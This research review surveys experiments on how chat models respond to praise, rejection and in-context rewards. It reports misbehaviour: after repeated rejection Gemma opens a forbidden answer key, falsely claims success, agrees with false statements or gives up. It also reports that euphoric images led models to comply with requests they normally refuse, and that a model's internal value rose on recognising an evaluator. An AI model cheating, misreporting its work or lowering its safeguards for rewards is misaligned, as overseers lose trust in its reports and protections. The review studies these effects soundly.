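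The next test used 72 new scenarios. Gemma received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or give up. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the difference came from the answer key, which Gemma opened 38 percentage points more often after rejection. In one case, it explained that it had "exhausted all logical approaches".

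Opening the answer key is the reaction to rejection that looks most like the effect of a reward signal. After the user repeatedly rejects its answers, the model takes a forbidden route to one the user might accept. But seven rejections, unlike seven neutral replies, are also evidence that the model's methods aren't working. A system that aimed only to solve the puzzle would have the same reason to look at the key. A text predictor might also produce this behaviour, because stories contain many people who cheat after repeated failure. Running the scenarios on base Gemma would help test the text-prediction explanation. To test the puzzle-solving explanation, an experimenter could give the model the same evidence of failure without any judgement from a user, for example by letting it check its own answers.

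Other results from the same experiments count against a general effect of disapproval. After rejection, Gemma was no worse at correcting errors that the experimenters had inserted into arithmetic solutions. We would expect a generally demoralised model to miss more of these errors, and might expect one working harder for approval to catch more. Jhaveri and colleagues also found that the frustration Gemma expressed didn't predict whether it would break a rule, although two internal measures of frustration and desperation did. This is another reason not to judge the model's reaction by how upset it sounds.

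Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make Gemma react less strongly, using five kinds of fine-tuning. Three used Gemma's own correct arithmetic solutions, retold in a calm or neutral voice, and two of these also included practice at reviewing work for errors. The fourth trained Gemma to play a joyful character, and the fifth used invented documents that present failure as a normal part of long projects. But if a trained model behaves better in a long conversation, that may be because it is reading the calmer replies it wrote earlier.

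The identical-history test removes this possibility. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the original Gemma and each trained version exactly the same conversations, including seven rejections and the original model's own replies. Every trained version then misbehaved less. They also gave the models histories with neutral replies, and in most cases the improvement was about as large:

| Training | Fall in misbehaviour after rejections | Fall after neutral replies | Repair of arithmetic errors |
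|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with review | 18.5 points | 14.7 points | Slightly better |
| Neutral solutions with review | 16.3 points | 18.3 points | About the same |
| Calm solutions, no review | 11.7 points | 14.3 points | Slightly worse |
| Joyful character | 29.2 points | 16.7 points | Worse |
| Documents about failure | 39.1 points | 20.4 points | Much worse |

The versions trained on arithmetic solutions, then, misbehaved less mostly because of a general change, not a change in how the model responds to rejection. Only the joyful character and the documents clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes, and both made Gemma worse at repairing errors. Perhaps a model that reacts less to failure also checks less carefully for mistakes, but this is a guess, because each of these two methods had only one training run.

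One of their less successful attempts is hard to explain as text prediction. They gave Gemma a prompt containing 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure. A model that was continuing the pattern should have stayed calm, but the examples produced negative emotion instead. Perhaps the complaints influenced Gemma more than the calm replies did.

Jhaveri and colleagues also answer a wider criticism from Xiao and colleagues, who argue that measures of AI welfare are meaningless because developers can create or remove the signs in training. The 280 pairs that calmed Gemma are a good example of this concern. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that a sign is weak evidence if training can remove it without changing others, and say that a real state of functional welfare should affect several kinds of behaviour together. Their evidence is mixed by that standard. Nearly every measure moved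 toward distress after rejection, but the situations that looked worst differed from one measure to another, and all the results come from one model.

### Thanks, kindness and the stop button

The experiments on Gemma mostly compare rejection with neutral replies, so they provide little evidence about praise. The widest study of positive experiences is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues. They tested 56 models for what they call functional wellbeing, a broader idea than Jhaveri and colleagues' functional welfare because it isn't tied to progress on a task. They asked models which of two experiences they preferred and how they were doing, measured how positive their replies sounded, and gave them a way to stop a conversation.

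Kindness and thanks raised models' scores on these wellbeing measures, and berating lowered them. Models also tended to end conversations that scored badly. The measures agreed more closely with each other in larger models, which suggests that they were measuring something more organised than random answers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* website also lists scores for common kinds of conversation, with zero separating good experiences from bad ones. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, creative or intellectual work +1.32 and coding +0.70. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, violent threats from the user −1.33, and jailbreaks (attempts to get around the model's safety rules) −1.63. Jailbreaks scored lowest even though they needn't contain any criticism of the model's work and can be full of flattery. If the scale mainly measured approval, we wouldn't expect them to rank below threats.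 The ranking looks closer to what companies train assistants to welcome or refuse, although conversations with users in crisis also scored very low (−1.34), and assistants are supposed to help with those.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that the researchers themselves acknowledge that a model trained to sound grateful when thanked and distressed when jailbroken may just be very good at giving those responses. Ren replies that models also show traits nobody is likely to have trained into them, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. But people show that preference too, and a model could have learned it by predicting the text they write. The example is therefore evidence against deliberate training as the whole explanation, but not against text prediction.

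Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, questions whether the system is expressing its own feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel in the situation. The same question applies when a model uses the stop button to end a conversation with an abusive user. Doing so reduces the criticism it receives, as the reward-signal explanation predicts, but it is also what a self-respecting assistant in a story would do, and possibly what the developers trained the model to do. Ending the conversation also gives up any chance of winning the user over, which would be strange if the model mainly wanted praise.

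Results also varied by company. Among the leading models in the Center's index of 500 realistic conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest wellbeing and Grok 4.2 the highest. An older Gemini model was also among the most distressed in Soligo and colleagues' tests. In every family on the index, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one. Ren suggests that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and find tedious work more boring, but different training for the larger models could produce the same pattern.

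The strongest sign of reward-like behaviour comes from inputs that researchers call euphorics. They adjusted images, starting from random noise, until models preferred them as strongly as possible. When a model chose repeatedly between several options and one of them delivered such an image, it came to choose that option most of the time. According to Gioino, when a user promised more euphorics, models that had already been exposed to them were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

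But the researchers had built the images to win this sort of choice. That explains fairly directly why models preferred them to other options, but not why the models became more willing to comply. The result shows that some inputs can influence a chat model as a reward would, but not whether ordinary thanks can. A closer test would offer "thank you" instead of an image, vary the users and tasks, and compare each chat model with its base version.

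## Whether models learn from rewards and criticism written in the prompt

Developers can deliberately train a model to treat words as rewards, using text in which rewards or comments accompany better and worse behaviour. Laskin and colleagues did this with numbers instead of words when they trained a transformer by algorithm distillation. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Is Enough* that the transformer also improved on slot-machine games whose best levers were the opposite of those in training, so it can't just have memorised which levers were best.

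*Chain of Hindsight*, a 2023 method by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, trained a language model on feedback written in words. The training text put a worse and a better answer to the same prompt side by side, with labels such as "bad" and "good". After learning to predict this text, the model wrote better answers when the prompt contained the label for a good one.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

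Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, extended the idea to free-form comments. Their *feedback-conditional policy* is a model that receives a question together with the comment its answer is supposed to earn. They built it from the base model Qwen2.5-7B:

1. The base model wrote eight answers to each problem. Luo and colleagues dropped problems on which all eight were right or all eight wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
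2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on the answers they kept.
3. They placed each comment in front of the problem and trained the model to predict the answer that had earned it.
4. To test the model, they put a favourable comment in front of a new problem.

If the training works perfectly, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, given the comment $f$, is

$$\pi(y\mid x,f) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(f\mid x,y)$$

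where $p(f\mid x,y)$ is the chance that the commenter would make that comment about that answer. This is the best possible model under the RLHF objective when $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the logarithm of that chance. Suppose the base model is right 40% of the time, and a certain favourable comment follows 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With that comment in the prompt, the trained model should be right $0.36/(0.36+0.06) = 86\%$ of the time. If a harsh comment follows 5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, asking for the harsh comment should cut accuracy to 5%. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example where "Excellent!" was a clue to an expert speaker, except that here the comment comes before the answer it describes.

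The comment in the prompt had a large effect on the trained model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. The model got 68.5% right when the comment was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion," and 17.1% right when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The base model got 63.8% right.

Luo and colleagues gave the same comments to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the released chat version, which had already gone through preference training. It scored 76.2% when the prompt told it to expect praise and 77.4% when the prompt told it to expect condemnation. Preference training had evidently not taught the model to respond to these comments as the special training had. But predicted criticism differs from criticism of finished work, and a helpful assistant has good reason to ignore the prediction.

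The specially trained model doesn't treat praise as a reward either. If it did, we would expect it to write well even when the prompt predicted criticism, but it writes bad answers as readily as good ones, depending on the comment in the prompt. It uses the comment as a description of the answer to produce, which it learned to do entirely by predicting text.

A second stage of training works more like reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues asked the model for answers that would earn praise, had GPT-5-nano comment on them, and trained the model on each answer together with the comment it received. Bad answers therefore became examples of what earns criticism. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 27.0% for the base model, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%, so written comments worked about as well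 as numerical scores.

Casual comments worked too. In a lighter version of the training, comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style comments. When the requested praise mentioned conciseness, answers got shorter from round to round and training became unstable, probably because short answers kept earning praise for being short. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on whole critiques may also learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

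### Learning from the user's next message

Real users seldom write reviews, but they often send another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use that message to change the model's weights. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no to "Is water wet?", the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The training software adds the complaint to the original prompt, as a message from the future, and runs the same model over the reply it has already written. For each token $y_k$ of that reply, it calculates

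$$A_k = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,o,y_{<k})}{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where $o$ is the user's next message. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive value and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If the complaint cuts the probability of the first unnecessary word from 50% to 5%, that word's value is −2.3.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9% to 46.1%. The smaller model got slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's new answers beat its original ones more than 85% of the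 time after only 50 exchanges. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model's style soon did too.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method directly links a user's reaction to the probability of the answer before it. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the values for a whole answer add up to the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. But the method depends on the model already responding sensibly to the follow-up message. It makes that response permanent but does not show how the model learned it. An unrelated follow-up, "What is 27*4?", produced values close to zero. Positive reactions, among other messages, produced values clearly different from zero, so praise can carry some information about the answer it follows.

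### Showing a chat model its past scores

Song and colleagues argue that released chat models can learn from rewards in a prompt without special training. In one test, they asked GPT-4.1 to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, they used a different prompt to have GPT-4.1 score each step from 0 to 3, based on how likely it seemed that the remaining numbers could still make 24. The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts, with each step's score beside it, labeled "Reward". In half of the rounds, they asked for an answer that would earn higher rewards, and in the other half, for one completely different from all earlier attempts.

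After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90 of 100 puzzles at least once. It solved 49 with 50 independent attempts at each, and 47 when it criticised its own work in words. Song and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out school science experiments. Its best scores averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts and 83 for self-criticism. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off improved from 22.5% to 46.7%, though self-criticism alone raised it to 43.3%.

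Asking for a different answer each time should help a model find a solution within 50 attempts, even without scores, so Song and colleagues removed the scores and kept only that request. The model did significantly worse. It also did worse when they set every reward to zero.

However, neither control shows that the model used the scores' values. Setting all the rewards to zero adds false information, because it marks promising attempts as failures. Keeping only the request for different answers removes both the scores and the instruction to build on earlier successes. A stronger control would keep the instructions the same and assign the scores to the wrong attempts.

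Another of their tests gave results that are harder to explain without the scores. GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 research papers from their titles alone. The papers came out after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. Scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while independent attempts and another self-criticism method soon levelled off. The reward didn't penalise extra words, so some of the gain could have come from longer abstracts.

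Song and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the 2,048 heads they examined paid noticeably more or less attention to high-reward answers than to low-reward ones, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This shows that the model processes the two kinds of answer differently, but not that it uses the difference to write better answers.

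### An experiment with "Good job!"

An older experiment comes closest to testing praise from a user. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had chat models sort short messages into categories, such as the 77 kinds of bank query in the Banking77 dataset or the 150 kinds of request in CLINC150. The prompt didn't list the categories, so the models had to guess. After a right guess, the prompt confirmed the category and added "Good job!", and after a wrong one, it added "You can do better!" The models then got a new query, with some of the earlier guesses and comments still in the prompt.

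The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in the version of the experiment where each prompt contained a random tenth of the stored guesses:

| Earlier guesses in the prompt | Final accuracy, Banking77 | Final accuracy, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Right guesses only, with praise | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Right and wrong guesses, with correct comments | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Right and wrong guesses, with praise and criticism swapped | 28.2% | 44.8% |
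| Right and wrong guesses, no comments | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Wrong guesses only, with criticism | 21.4% | 20.8% |

The comments made a difference, since accuracy was 13 to 18 points higher with correct comments than with swapped ones. But the model did much better still when the software deleted its wrong guesses than when the software kept them and marked them as wrong. If the model had been good at learning from criticism, those extra examples should have helped, or at least done no harm. In the simplest version, with all the guesses and comments in the prompt, the model learned almost nothing.

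Most of the benefit may therefore have come from how the software selected examples. Once the wrong guesses are gone, the prompt is a list of correctly sorted queries, and language models are good at continuing such lists. "Good job!" might add nothing, but Monea and colleagues didn't test right guesses with the praise removed, so we can't tell.

The swapped comments also provide a version of the flipped-judgement test, in which a model seeking praise should become less accurate. Llama's accuracy instead rose from 17% to 28% on one dataset and from 25% to 45% on the other. Monea and colleagues call the gains without correct feedback negligible, but a 20-point gain is large. Just seeing earlier queries and plausible category names seems to have helped.

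Feedback mattered most when Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless numbered labels, because the models then had no other way to learn which label belonged to which kind of query. Without feedback, the models didn't improve at all. When the prompt kept only praised guesses, Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2% to 45%. We would expect this from any system that learns from examples.

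### Changing the scores but keeping the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the controls missing from Song and colleagues' work. In their main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B made repeated attempts at 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each new prompt contained earlier attempts at the same task with their scores. In other versions, Kwon and colleagues flipped the scores so that the best attempts had the worst scores, replaced the scores with random numbers, or removed them.

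The model improved on independent attempts by nearly the same amount in every version. Flipping the scores lowered results slightly on the programming problems. With true scores, the model did 2.8 percentage points better than with random ones on MBPP+ and 0.5 better on HumanEval+, but 0.8 points worse on ScienceWorld's larger scale. The margins of error are wide, and the real advantage on MBPP+ could be anywhere from −4 to +10 points. True scores might have had a moderate benefit, but the model clearly didn't need them to improve.

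In the main experiment, later prompts include the model's earlier attempts as well as their scores, so the prompts gradually diverge between versions. Kwon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same five attempts in every version, using 30 problems from each programming benchmark and six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results were better than with independent attempts in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but true scores beat both random and flipped scores in only 14.

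That count may understate how useful the scores are. When all three versions solve a problem perfectly, they tie, and Kwon and colleagues treat a tie as showing no effect of the scores. Ties were probably common, because without them chance alone should have put the true scores first in at least a third of the 147 cases, or about 49, even if the scores had no effect.

They then measured how often Qwen3.5-9B copied earlier programs. With no earlier attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of its programs matched one of the ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts without scores raised the rate to 34.3%. The rate was 30.5% with true scores, and labelling every attempt a total failure lowered it only to about 27%. Telling the model to try a meaningfully different approach left the rate at about 30%.

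The scores affected copying in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Showing the model its worst attempt raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token, while adding a score changed this figure by at most 0.058, or 14% as much. The score seems to matter more for the best attempt. The model wrote that attempt 1.1% of the time without seeing it, 1.8% after seeing it and 3.0% after seeing it with its true score, so the score added more than seeing the attempt did. Both effects were small compared with that of position, as the model copied the best attempt about 13% of the time when it was moved to the end of the list.

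Kwon and colleagues also damaged the attempts themselves. On MBPP+, the model's programs passed 24.5% of the tests when the prompt contained real earlier attempts, 24.3% when the middle lines of those attempts were in random order, and 25.1% when each attempt mixed lines from two programs. Most of the mixed programs wouldn't run. Attempts at a different problem halved the score to 12.2%. The model apparently used the attempts as a source of relevant code rather than as a record of what had worked. Shuffling did no harm on ScienceWorld either, but the model did about as well there with attempts at a different task, so the real attempts may not have helped much.

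Kwon and colleagues conclude that this is ordinary learning from examples with a reward attached, rather than reinforcement learning. They compare it with a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that examples in a prompt remain useful even when their labels are random.

### Why the results differ

| | Song and colleagues | Monea and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number puzzles, writing, science game, mathematics | Sorting queries | Programming, science game |
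| Main models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Feedback | Numbers, often for each step | Praise or criticism of each guess | Usually one number for each attempt |
| Changes to the feedback | Removed or set to zero | Removed, swapped or filtered | Removed, flipped or random |
| Effect of the feedback's content | Reported as essential, but not isolated | 13–18 points between correct and swapped comments | Little or none with numbers |

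ScienceWorld is the best place to compare Song and colleagues with Kwon and colleagues, because both used it. Song and colleagues placed each reward directly after the action that earned it. In one game about melting or boiling water, focusing on the water earned 66 points, which made it obvious which action to repeat. Kwon and colleagues gave the model the total for each game, so it had to work out which actions had mattered. Their model was also probably weaker, and Kwon and colleagues leave open whether very large models would make more use of scores.

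How much new information the feedback contains probably matters too. A model may already be able to tell whether a program works by reading it, so a score would add little, but without feedback it can't tell whether a meaningless label belongs to a query about a lost bank card. This would explain why Monea and colleagues found that, without feedback, models learned something when the category names made sense but nothing when the labels were meaningless.

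Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. For the number puzzles, Song and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, which favours a method that produces varied answers. Kwon and colleagues' main graphs show the average score of the current attempt, where variety helps less.

I think Kwon and colleagues have the better evidence that repeated attempts can improve without meaningful scores, since random scores worked about as well as true ones. But their result doesn't extend to every kind of feedback. When they replaced ScienceWorld's numerical scores with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", flipping the feedback hurt performance noticeably more than it had with numbers. The words may have been easier for the model to use.

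### From scores to "great job"

A user's praise usually contains less information than a score. "Great job" doesn't show which part of an answer was good or how the answer compares with others, and the user's next request is often about something else. If an accurate score for the same problem has only a small effect on the next attempt, we should expect vague praise to teach a model even less about doing the next task. Praise could still affect the tone of a reply or lead a model to repeat a style the user seemed to like.

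Praise may have some effect, given the stronger effect of words in ScienceWorld and the 13-to-18-point gain from correct comments in the sorting task. Chat models have also seen far more ordinary praise and criticism than lists of attempts with numerical rewards. But in the sorting task, "Good job!" always came with a statement that a particular category was correct, so the experiment can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of learning the right answer.

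Kwon and colleagues' copying results also matter for testing praise in a conversation. A good answer left in the prompt can improve the next one whether or not the user praised it, and a bad answer can worsen it even if the user has called it wrong. To measure the effect of the user's reaction, an experimenter has to keep the earlier answers identical and change only the reaction.

None of these prompt experiments compares a base model with its preference-trained version. Monea and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models. Running their sorting task on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would be a fairly direct test. The 2023 MINT results give some indication, since the largest LLaMA-2 model gained about as much from written advice with RLHF as without it. Algorithm distillation works by prediction alone, so a chat model that uses rewards in its prompt did not necessarily learn to do so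 from preference training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of preference training, because they applied their method to OLMo 3 both before and after DPO. Learning from users' follow-up messages raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.9 points without DPO and by 1.4 points with it. We might expect a larger difference if DPO had made the model much better at using people's reactions. But the comparison is indirect, because both versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and they started from very different win rates, 34.3% and 50.4%.

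## The internal signal for how well a task is going

Scores written in a prompt often have little effect on a model's next attempt, but a model may still keep its own estimate of how well it is doing. In RLHF, a separate value function often predicts the reward. Several research teams have looked for a similar signal inside the chat model itself, a pattern of activity that rises when a task is going well and falls when it is going badly. Praise such as "great job" could act as a reward if it raised this signal and the rise then changed what the model did.

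### Finding a direction and steering along it

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for every token it processes. These numbers are the token's *activations*, and we can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many properties of text correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find a property's direction, researchers record activations from text with the property and from text without it, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

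Suppose each token had only two numbers. If tokens with the property average (5, 5) and tokens without it average (2, 1), the direction is the difference, (3, 4). The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A new token at (4, 3) points almost the same way as (3, 4), so the cosine is 0.96, while for a token at (4, −3) the cosine is 0.

A high cosine shows that the activations correlate with the property, but the model might not use that information. Researchers test this by *steering*, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding the direction (3, 4) to the activations (4, −3) gives (7, 1), which raises their cosine with the direction from 0 to 0.71. If the direction represents confidence and the model uses it, steering should make the model act more confidently. Any large change to the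 activations can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also steers with random directions of the same length.

### The hidden-rule game

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used a guessing game to look for a signal of success in Qwen3-8B, an open chat model. The player must rewrite a paragraph to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only "+1" or "−1". After a success or five failed attempts, the player gets a new paragraph with the same rule. The player works out the rule between the second and sixth paragraphs, and from then on every first attempt succeeds.

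Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 games in Qwen's style, using 50 rules, instead of having Qwen play. This let them control when the player discovered the rule. They then ran the text through Qwen and recorded its activations.

They took the first paragraph after the discovery, when the player already knew what to do. One example is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The dash satisfies the rule, so the words after it come at a point where success is certain. The *value axis* is the average difference between the activations after and before that point:

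$$\text{value axis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of games, $\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$ is one layer's average activation over the tokens before the paragraph in game $i$ meets the rule, and $\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}}$ is the same layer's average over the tokens after that point. The main experiments use layer 21. The internal value of a piece of text is the average cosine similarity between its activations and this axis.

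Both sets of tokens come before the user's reply to that paragraph. The axis therefore compares text that is about to earn a +1 with text that hasn't yet done enough to earn one, and doesn't measure what happens in the model when the +1 arrives.

On 25 new rules, a token after the rule was met had a higher value on the axis than a token before it more than 95% of the time. The axis also worked outside the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 AIME mathematics problems, then asked whether its answer was correct. The value was higher on "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when the question was whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't just respond to agreement. The value also dropped when Qwen began to change course with a word like "Wait" or "Actually". Correct code tended to have a higher value than versions with bugs or shuffled lines.

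Steering toward high value made Qwen more likely to predict that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and less likely to backtrack. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, steering toward high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering toward low value led to long, rambling explanations in the comments. The axis seems to control something like the model's confidence in its current approach, which can be high even when the approach is wrong.

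### What happens when training rewards one word

To find out whether preference training changes this signal, Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a different word from a short list. One copy might learn to pick "accordion" over "dolphin", "broccoli" and "bolt cutter". The copies chose their assigned word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues put each option in turn into the model's answer and measured its internal value. After DPO training, the preferred word had the highest value more often, even though the DPO loss contains nothing about internal value. The share of trials in which it ranked highest rose from 21%, about chance level, to 36.2%, and the share increased for 44 of the 50 words. When they trained other copies to avoid a word, the share of trials in which that word had the *lowest* value rose from 21.9% to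 27.3%.

The change carried over to ordinary sentences placed in the model's answer, such as one about cruise-ship entertainers mastering the accordion. In these sentences, the value of the preferred word rose about 25 times as much as the value of words preferred by other copies.

It also carried over to an unrelated task. Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of the trained models 225 programming problems and told them to use the preferred word when naming the solution and its variables. The models wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), much as they did when steered toward high value. Other words had little effect, and avoided words made the programs longer.

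This experiment is close to a test that pairs a nonsense word with reward in training and then uses the word on a new task. An arbitrary word became an internal sign of success because training had rewarded it, and using it made the model behave as if its programming task was going well. The reward-signal explanation predicts this kind of transfer. But the models gave the word as their own answer in training rather than receiving it as a comment on an answer, and they used it in their programs because they were following an instruction.

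The preferred word's internal value also can't explain most of the models' choices. They picked the word in 88% of trials, although it had the highest value in only 36%, so DPO must have taught them to pick it mostly through some other mechanism.

The shorter programs may also have a simpler explanation. In the example Jiang and colleagues give, the model's entire answer is a single word. Training with such answers could have made the preferred word a cue for short answers, and an avoided word a weaker cue. Repeating the experiment with the preferred word inside long, detailed answers would distinguish the two explanations.

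Other kinds of training also changed the signal. Fine-tuning Qwen on the answers to a mathematics or science test, without any preferred and rejected pairs, raised the signal on correct answers to new questions from the same test. Across about 57,000 real user prompts, the signal in the chat version of Qwen was high on narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a document, and low on politically sensitive ones, such as "is Taiwan China?". The base model did not show this pattern. The result is consistent with the chat version having learned which requests it can satisfy, but the two versions differ by all of Qwen's later training, so preference training may not be the cause.

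In another case, the expectation of being tested seemed to raise the value. Other researchers had trained a larger model on invented documents to recognise "Wood Labs" as a company that evaluates AI. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for this model and found higher values for prompts that mentioned Wood Labs than for prompts that suggested ordinary use. This difference was almost absent before the training on invented documents. The model may have linked evaluation with reward, or the evaluations may just have had clearer criteria for success.

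### The same word in the user's prompt

The value axis behaved differently in the user's message, where praise appears, than in the model's answer. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's prompt. Steering an option toward high value within the prompt also did not make Qwen choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable a word is.

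They also found a second direction that did respond to words in the prompt. This *boundary axis* comes from the same games, but it compares the whole paragraph in which the player discovers the rule, before any +1, with the whole next paragraph, after the first +1. DPO raised the preferred word's position on this axis in both the prompt and the answer. In Qwen before the word training, steering an option upward along this axis within the prompt increased how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%.

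Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval. This is the closest they come to finding an internal signal for approval. However, the two paragraphs differ in more than the +1. In the second, the player is also sure of the rule and further into the conversation, so the axis could partly represent certainty or position in the conversation. The words they tested on the axis were names of things, such as "accordion", and nobody has yet reported how praise such as "great job" affects it.

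### Rulers, card indexes and receipts

In *How's It Going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several language models to move through a maze of emoji, choosing one of four directions at each step. Reaching a ruler earned a positive reward, reaching a card index earned a negative one, and reaching a receipt earned neither. The researchers picked these emoji because none has an obviously good or bad meaning.

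They then averaged the models' activations for moves that led to each kind of emoji. If $a_+$, $a_-$ and $a_0$ are the averages for rewarded, punished and neutral moves, the reward and punishment vectors are roughly

$$v_+ = a_+ - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_- + a_0), \qquad v_- = a_- - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_+ + a_0)$$

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The formula makes this more likely because it subtracts each average from the other, but the vectors were still nearly opposite when Han and colleagues subtracted only the neutral average.

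Outside the maze, the punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it resembled the directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves negatively, express more doubt, refuse more requests and backtrack excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues got similar results with the emoji swapped, with models of different sizes and families, and with different reinforcement learning algorithms. The line between the two vectors also distinguished right from wrong answers on mathematics and general knowledge questions, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence. Han and colleagues call this line a *functional welfare axis*, an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

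Steering with these vectors had much the same effects on copies of the models that had never been trained on the maze, and on models trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning had therefore linked moves in the maze to an axis that the models already had, presumably from predicting text about people who succeed and fail. We would expect this from Turner's account, in which reward strengthens existing computations.

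The effects also largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. The axis is therefore not specific to reward, and any training that gives a model something to aim for may involve it. Preference training could well link good answers to this axis, but so could the fine-tuning that normally comes before preference training.

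The maze was meant to contain nothing with a good or bad meaning, so it can't show how a model handles praise. Han doubts that the trained models like the rewarded ruler emoji outside the maze, although the team did not study this rigorously. If training on reward doesn't make a model want the ruler elsewhere, there is less reason to expect it to make a model want compliments.

### Rejection, praise and the pain direction

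Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched for a representation of pain, broadly defined to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. They wrote 200 short sentences, half about painful situations and half about related but non-painful ones, such as fear, anger, bad news and harmless bodily sensations. In each of 25 open models, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation for the non-painful sentences from the average for the painful ones, then removed from it the patterns that varied most among the non-painful sentences. The direction distinguished pain from the other sentences about as well in the 11 base models as in the 14 chat models, so training on text prediction alone seems to be enough to produce it.

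They then measured this direction at the end of short conversations, just before the model would reply. The scores below are in standard deviations from each model's average, and they are averages over the 25 models:

| What the user does | Score on the pain direction |
|---|---|
| Gaslights the model | +0.85 |
| Repeatedly rejects its work | +0.72 |
| Insults it angrily | +0.64 |
| Threatens to shut it down | +0.23 |
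| Validates it | +0.05 |
| Shows it compassion | −0.03 |
| Praises it | −0.10 |
| Makes a neutral request or chats | −0.35 |
| Describes their own suffering | −0.60 |

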